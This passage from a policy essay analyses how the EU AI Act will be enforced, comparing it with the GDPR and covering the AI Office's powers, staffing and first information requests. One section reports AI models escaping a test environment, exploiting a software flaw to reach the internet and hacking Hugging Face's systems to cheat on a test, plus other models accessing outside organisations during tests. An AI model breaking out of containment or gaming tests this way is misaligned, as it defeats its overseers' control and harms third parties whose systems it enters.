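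The bottleneck part of premise 3 therefore fails for national enforcement. But the AI Act sets no deadline for the investigation, where most of the GDPR's delay arose. The Irish authorities would still matter in practice, because the company's engineers and offices are in Ireland and French inspectors cannot simply enter those offices.

The AI Act also lacks the GDPR's safeguard against lenient draft decisions. Its objection procedure begins only after an authority restricts a system, so if the French authority closes its file without acting, other countries cannot use it to object. They can investigate the tool themselves if they have the staff.

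Polish authorities also have a reason not to investigate, since a successful French investigation would protect Polish workers at no cost to Poland. If every authority reasons this way, nobody investigates. France and Poland could also both investigate, demand the same documents and reach different conclusions. Authorities can reduce this risk by proposing joint investigations with the Commission. Inaction seems the greater danger for now, because duplication requires at least two authorities to open a case, and in mid-June 2026 neither France nor Poland had finished the law that would name its authorities.

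### Complaints, and what the critics have said about the AI Act

ICCL compared the AI Act with the GDPR in February 2022, three years before Zhou did and while the Act was still a proposal. Its letter to the Commission argued that many of the likely problems "repeat those of GDPR enforcement" and made four proposals, with mixed success:

| ICCL's proposal | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Strengthen enforcement after sale, and consider expert support for it at EU level | Partly adopted: a panel of up to 60 independent experts supports national authorities on request |
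| Rely less on companies' own assessments, by registering all AI systems and reporting malfunctions and near misses | Mostly rejected: registration centres on high-risk uses, and the duty to report covers serious incidents |
| Give complainants legal standing, deadlines for a response and a right to sue the company | Partly adopted: anyone may complain, but without standing or deadlines |
| Let authorities inspect systems remotely and without notice | Largely adopted: authorities can use their inspection powers remotely and, under strict conditions, obtain source code |

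The third proposal matters most for the comparison. Complainants can sue a DPA that ignores them, whereas an AI Act authority only has to take complaints into account. Consumer organisations can bring collective lawsuits against companies under a separate EU directive, but these lawsuits do not oblige the authority to act.

This weaker right lets authorities put serious breaches ahead of minor complaints, which DPAs struggled to do. But outsiders would have a much weaker legal basis for suing a reluctant regulator to make it act, as noyb's chair did in Ireland.

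In July 2025, ICCL wanted to complain that TikTok's recommender systems harmed children in ways the AI Act bans. Shrishak (2025), in *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions*, told the Irish government that ICCL could not do so because Ireland's list of authorities did not specify who enforced the bans. Shrishak expected the bans to become enforceable that August, when the Act's penalty rules began to apply, whereas the Commission's timeline starts enforcement a year later. Ireland has since designated its authorities, but the complaint would now probably go to the AI Office because TikTok is a very large online platform.

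In September 2025, 31 organisations, including Access Now, complained in EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025) that almost no member state had met its obligations. They urged governments to pass their laws that year and the Commission to press them to do so. The full text, published by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, describes a "vicious cycle" in which talk of postponing the Act made governments hesitate to prepare for it, and their lack of preparation strengthened the case for postponement. The Omnibus later bore this out by postponing the high-risk rules. The letter overstated the problem when it said that the missing authorities left the rules on general-purpose models unenforceable, because the Commission enforces those rules itself.

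Neither ICCL nor noyb signed the letter. ICCL had made its own case about the AI Act. noyb's statistics on fines and delays are about the GDPR. They support premise 1, but they are not enough by themselves to support a conclusion about the AI Act.

### Is product safety a better comparison?

The AI Act regulates AI systems as products, and EU product law relies heavily on checks before sale. If those checks work, authorities have fewer breaches to find afterwards. However, outside bodies assess only some high-risk systems, mainly certain biometric tools and AI in products that already need independent testing. A company that sells recruitment software generally does its own assessment. ICCL distrusted such self-assessment because, in its experience, online advertising companies had widely neglected the impact assessments that the GDPR requires. The mood-scoring tool would face no check before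 sale, because the Act has no approval procedure for systems it bans.

Defenders of the national authorities can also point to the authorities' experience. CMS argues that no single body could supervise AI in banks, medical devices and lifts, so the existing regulators of each have to do it. The European Data Protection Supervisor told a European Parliament working group in March 2026 that DPAs were already regulating AI under data protection law before the Act. Germany plans to let the bodies that assess machinery and radio equipment apply to assess AI as well, according to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. This experience addresses the worry that authorities are starting from nothing, but it is less useful against a biased recruitment tool, since an expert in lifts or radio equipment may know little about machine learning or discrimination.

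The best reply to the critics is that a lack of cases so far proves little, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply and national authorities have been able to enforce the bans only since August 2026.

The AI Act's procedures resemble those of product safety law more than those of the GDPR. The Act's market surveillance authorities take most of their powers from the EU's general regulation on product inspections, and the objection procedure in the French example is a standard feature of product law. But the record for toys and electrical goods is hardly reassuring. When the Commission proposed that regulation in 2017, it reported that about a third of inspected toys and more than half of inspected electronics broke EU rules. Inspectors target suspicious products, so the true rates were probably lower, but many illegal products were clearly reaching shops.

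The GDPR remains the better guide to cases where the harm is hard to see or the law is open to dispute. A laboratory test can show that a toy contains a banned chemical, but to show that a recruitment tool disadvantages women, an authority needs the company's data and a view on what counts as discrimination, and a large company will contest both. For ordinary AI products, the product safety record suggests a different deficit. Most companies would never be inspected, whereas the problem in the GDPR's big cases was waiting years for one regulator's decision.

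## Does the AI Office solve the problem or move it?

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act has a single enforcer for general-purpose models, the Commission's AI Office, so the largest AI developers cannot get a more lenient regulator by moving their headquarters. If the Office works well, premise 4 is false for an important part of the Act, but if it is slow or timid, enforcement will have the same bottleneck in Brussels that the GDPR has in Ireland.

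### The case for a central enforcer

Legal scholars have proposed a central enforcer for the GDPR too, but only for some cases. When a Dutch web shop ignores a Belgian customer's request to delete an account, the two national authorities can settle the matter between them. A dispute over how Meta uses the data of people in all 27 EU countries is harder to settle, because the law is open to argument, every authority has a stake in the answer, and the company's choice of headquarters decides which authority leads the case.

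When one national authority handles a case for the whole Union, its own country funds the work. Ireland's authority had a budget of €19.1 million in 2021, and money spent investigating Meta was not available for complaints about Irish hospitals or employers. Ireland's economy also relies heavily on companies like Meta. This need not influence the regulator, but it gives people elsewhere a reason to distrust its lenient decisions. An EU body would be less exposed to both problems, and it could leave ordinary cases to national authorities. EU merger control already works roughly this way, with the Commission reviewing the largest deals.

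The argument is, if anything, stronger for AI models. A chatbot uses the same model in every member state, so 27 separate evaluations would waste the time of experts, who are scarce everywhere.

However, the scholars wanted an independent supervisory authority, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires for data protection. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes laws and negotiates trade deals.

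### What the Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce rules that model providers already had to follow for a year. A case that escalated fully would go through these steps:

1. The Office discusses the problem with the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice".
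2. If the dialogue is not enough, the Office requests documents and information. It can fine a provider merely for refusing, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
3. It evaluates the model and can request access to it for that purpose.
4. It requires the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
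5. It fines the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

The percentage gives the higher limit once turnover passes €500 million. It is lower than the GDPR's 4%, but Ireland's uncollected fines suggest that the maximum matters less than whether companies pay. The Office has an advantage here because an appeal to the EU courts, unlike an appeal in Ireland, does not automatically suspend a Commission fine. Companies usually have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

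The Digital Omnibus put the Office in sole charge of certain AI systems. For these systems, the Office can also inspect premises, accept binding commitments from companies and impose periodic penalty payments, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

National authorities still supervise the systems that the Omnibus excluded. These include some AI for financial institutions and AI used in the administration of justice, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS. A bank's chatbot may therefore have a different supervisor from a similar chatbot that a technology company sells.

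Articles 75c and 75d of the amended Act require procedural rules for the Office's cases against AI systems, but these rules were still a draft in November 2026. The draft covers limitation periods, which set how long the Office has to act, and access to the Commission's case file. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports both, and asks for equal treatment on time limits and better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. Protecting third parties matters more for enforcement, because a start-up that depends on a large developer's model has good reason not to complain if the developer might find out.

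### Who would handle the mood-scoring tool

The Omnibus also affects the earlier example of software that scores employees' moods on video calls. The ban on such tools is the same for every supplier, but the enforcer varies. The division below follows the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026):

| Situation | Who enforces the ban |
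|---|---|
| An Irish company builds the tool on another firm's model | National authorities, such as those in France and Poland |
| The company builds it on its own general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A very large online platform integrates the tool into its service | AI Office |
| An EU institution uses the tool on its own staff | European Data Protection Supervisor |

If the company uses its own model, the French authority cannot open a case against it, however many French workers complain. The authority could still pursue the French employer. The procedure for objections between countries is no longer necessary, because one decision from Brussels covers the whole Union.

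But central enforcement also removes a safeguard. Poland can still act if France ignores a tool built on another firm's model, but no national authority can take over a case the AI Office ignores when the tool is built on the seller's own model. In this respect the Office resembles a lead authority under the GDPR, though with less oversight, because no board of other regulators can overrule it. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU courts, but that does little for workers when the Office hasn't made a decision.

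The dividing line may also cause disputes. A vendor comes under a different regulator if it replaces a rented model with its own. One that heavily modifies a freely available model may argue about whose model it is.

### Thirty-six staff or 145

Critics of the AI Office's capacity often cite the number 36, which comes from reports such as *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That number covers only the unit that evaluates models. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the whole Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

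Earlier in the year Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, mostly with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The small differences between these counts may come from their dates or from who counts as a member of the unit.

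*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, September 2026), an article on a Czech site, reports that eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030. The article compares 36 officials with the entire EU's AI ecosystem, which is misleading because it leaves out the rest of the AI Office and every national authority.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement ahead. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone, so the fair comparison is with the 72 people in the Office's safety and compliance teams, not all 145 staff. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to those two teams, the teams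 would have 110 people.

Whether 72 people are enough depends on their workload. The Office sent its first information requests to just over 30 companies, which leaves about two people per company. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group behind a letter urging the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. DPAs have less freedom to choose their cases. The Office can also draw on the Act's panel of independent experts.

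The Omnibus makes it harder for the AI Office to concentrate on a few companies. It added chatbots, image generators and the AI features of very large platforms to the Office's work, along with the bans and transparency rules that apply to them. Evaluating whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack is a different job from checking whether a shopping assistant tells its users that it is AI. If the same people do both, complaints about ordinary products could crowd out the evaluations, just as complaints crowded out large investigations at many DPAs.

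### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

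The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) shows that the Commission had already sent the requests when it publicly confirmed them on 1 September, the date some accounts give for them. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, had to answer additional questions.

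Three weeks is fast, but the GDPR's worst delays came after authorities had opened their cases. An information request is only a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, and the Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings under the AI Act by early December 2026.

The Commission also left some companies out. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the Commission was already in close dialogue with certain developers. Dialogue can solve a problem faster than a formal case, and most large developers have signed the Office's voluntary code of practice, which gives it commitments to hold them to. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign. But dialogue takes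 place in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a regulator is getting results or putting off a confrontation.

Outsiders can send information to the Office through three channels:

- The general complaint tool is open to any person or organisation, but covers only AI systems that the Office supervises.
- A separate channel, which the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes, lets companies that build on a model report its provider.
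- The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees. It has existed since November 2025, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It is the only one of the three that accepts anonymous reports, as PPC Land points out.

A civil liberties group complaining about a model itself, rather than a chatbot built on it, doesn't clearly fit any of these. It can still write to the Commission, but it has far less legal leverage than noyb has under the GDPR.

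### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them the company's flagship, broke out of their test environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test. That month Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems.

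Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The Commission's account is different. On 31 July it said it was in talks with both companies, according to a Reuters report in Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes an official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. If the quotation is accurate, Benifei was wrong about what the Commission knew, but his call for a more active regulator does not depend on that.

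In July the Commission could not yet investigate or fine anyone under these rules, so its inaction that month is not evidence of weak enforcement. By October the Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission also held a special meeting of its expert panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

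It is less clear whether the Act covers the break-in at all, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say that this puts testing outside the Office's authority. If they are right, the Office could not punish the escape even with 1,000 staff, and only legislators could close the gap in the law's scope.

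There are reasons to doubt that the exemption for activity before a model's release is so broad. The Commission says that providers must notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty can begin before release. It also lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that these providers must address. And if OpenAI's flagship was already on the market, the exemption would be hard to apply to it.

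The Office's requests suggest it does not consider the matter closed. If it concludes that the Act applies and then leaves the case unresolved for years, critics will have their first real example of an enforcement deficit at the AI Office. If it concludes that the exemption applies, they will have an argument for amending the Act.

### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

Under the DSA, the Commission already supervises the largest platforms, while national authorities supervise the rest. De Gregorio and Demková (2025), in *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook*, warn that this arrangement may sideline national authorities, and they question whether the Commission can manage its growing workload. Vergnolle raised the same concern about the DMA in 2021.

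The DSA began much as the AI Act has. In January 2024 the Commission sent information requests to 17 companies about services including Amazon's store, Google Search and TikTok (The Star, *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta*, 2024). If the answers suggest a breach, the Commission can open formal proceedings and eventually impose a fine of up to 6% of turnover. It opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

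Two years is less than half the time the Meta advertising case took under the GDPR, but it is still slow for AI. If the Office opened a case in January 2027 and took two years, it would decide in early 2029. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. A fine could still deter others, but an order to fix the model might come too late to matter. The Office may therefore achieve more through early orders and access to models than through fines.

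A closer comparison is the formal DSA investigation that the Commission opened in January 2026 into the use of X's chatbot, Grok, to generate sexualised images of women and underage girls without their consent (Armangau and Mc Mahon, 2026, *Virkkunen warns X of ‘clear obligations’ amid EU investigation into Grok*). Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that generate such images, and the AI Office enforces that ban on very large platforms. Enforcing it will be an early test of the Office's speed, because the harm is visible and the Commission has already been investigating Grok for months.

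Trade pressure is a separate worry, because most of the leading AI developers are American. US President Donald Trump has threatened retaliation over the DSA, according to eNCA's *EU queries Apple, Google, Microsoft over financial scams*. When the Commission announced in 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the DMA, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Unlike an independent data protection authority, the Commission cannot reply that trade is not its business, because it conducts the EU's trade negotiations.

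The Google fine shows that the Commission can act despite the threats. The Commission may be better placed to resist them than a small member state whose tax revenue depends on a few American firms. But pressure is easiest to see when the Commission fines a company anyway. If the pressure worked, the Commission would more likely not open an investigation at all, and there would be no decision for anyone to appeal.
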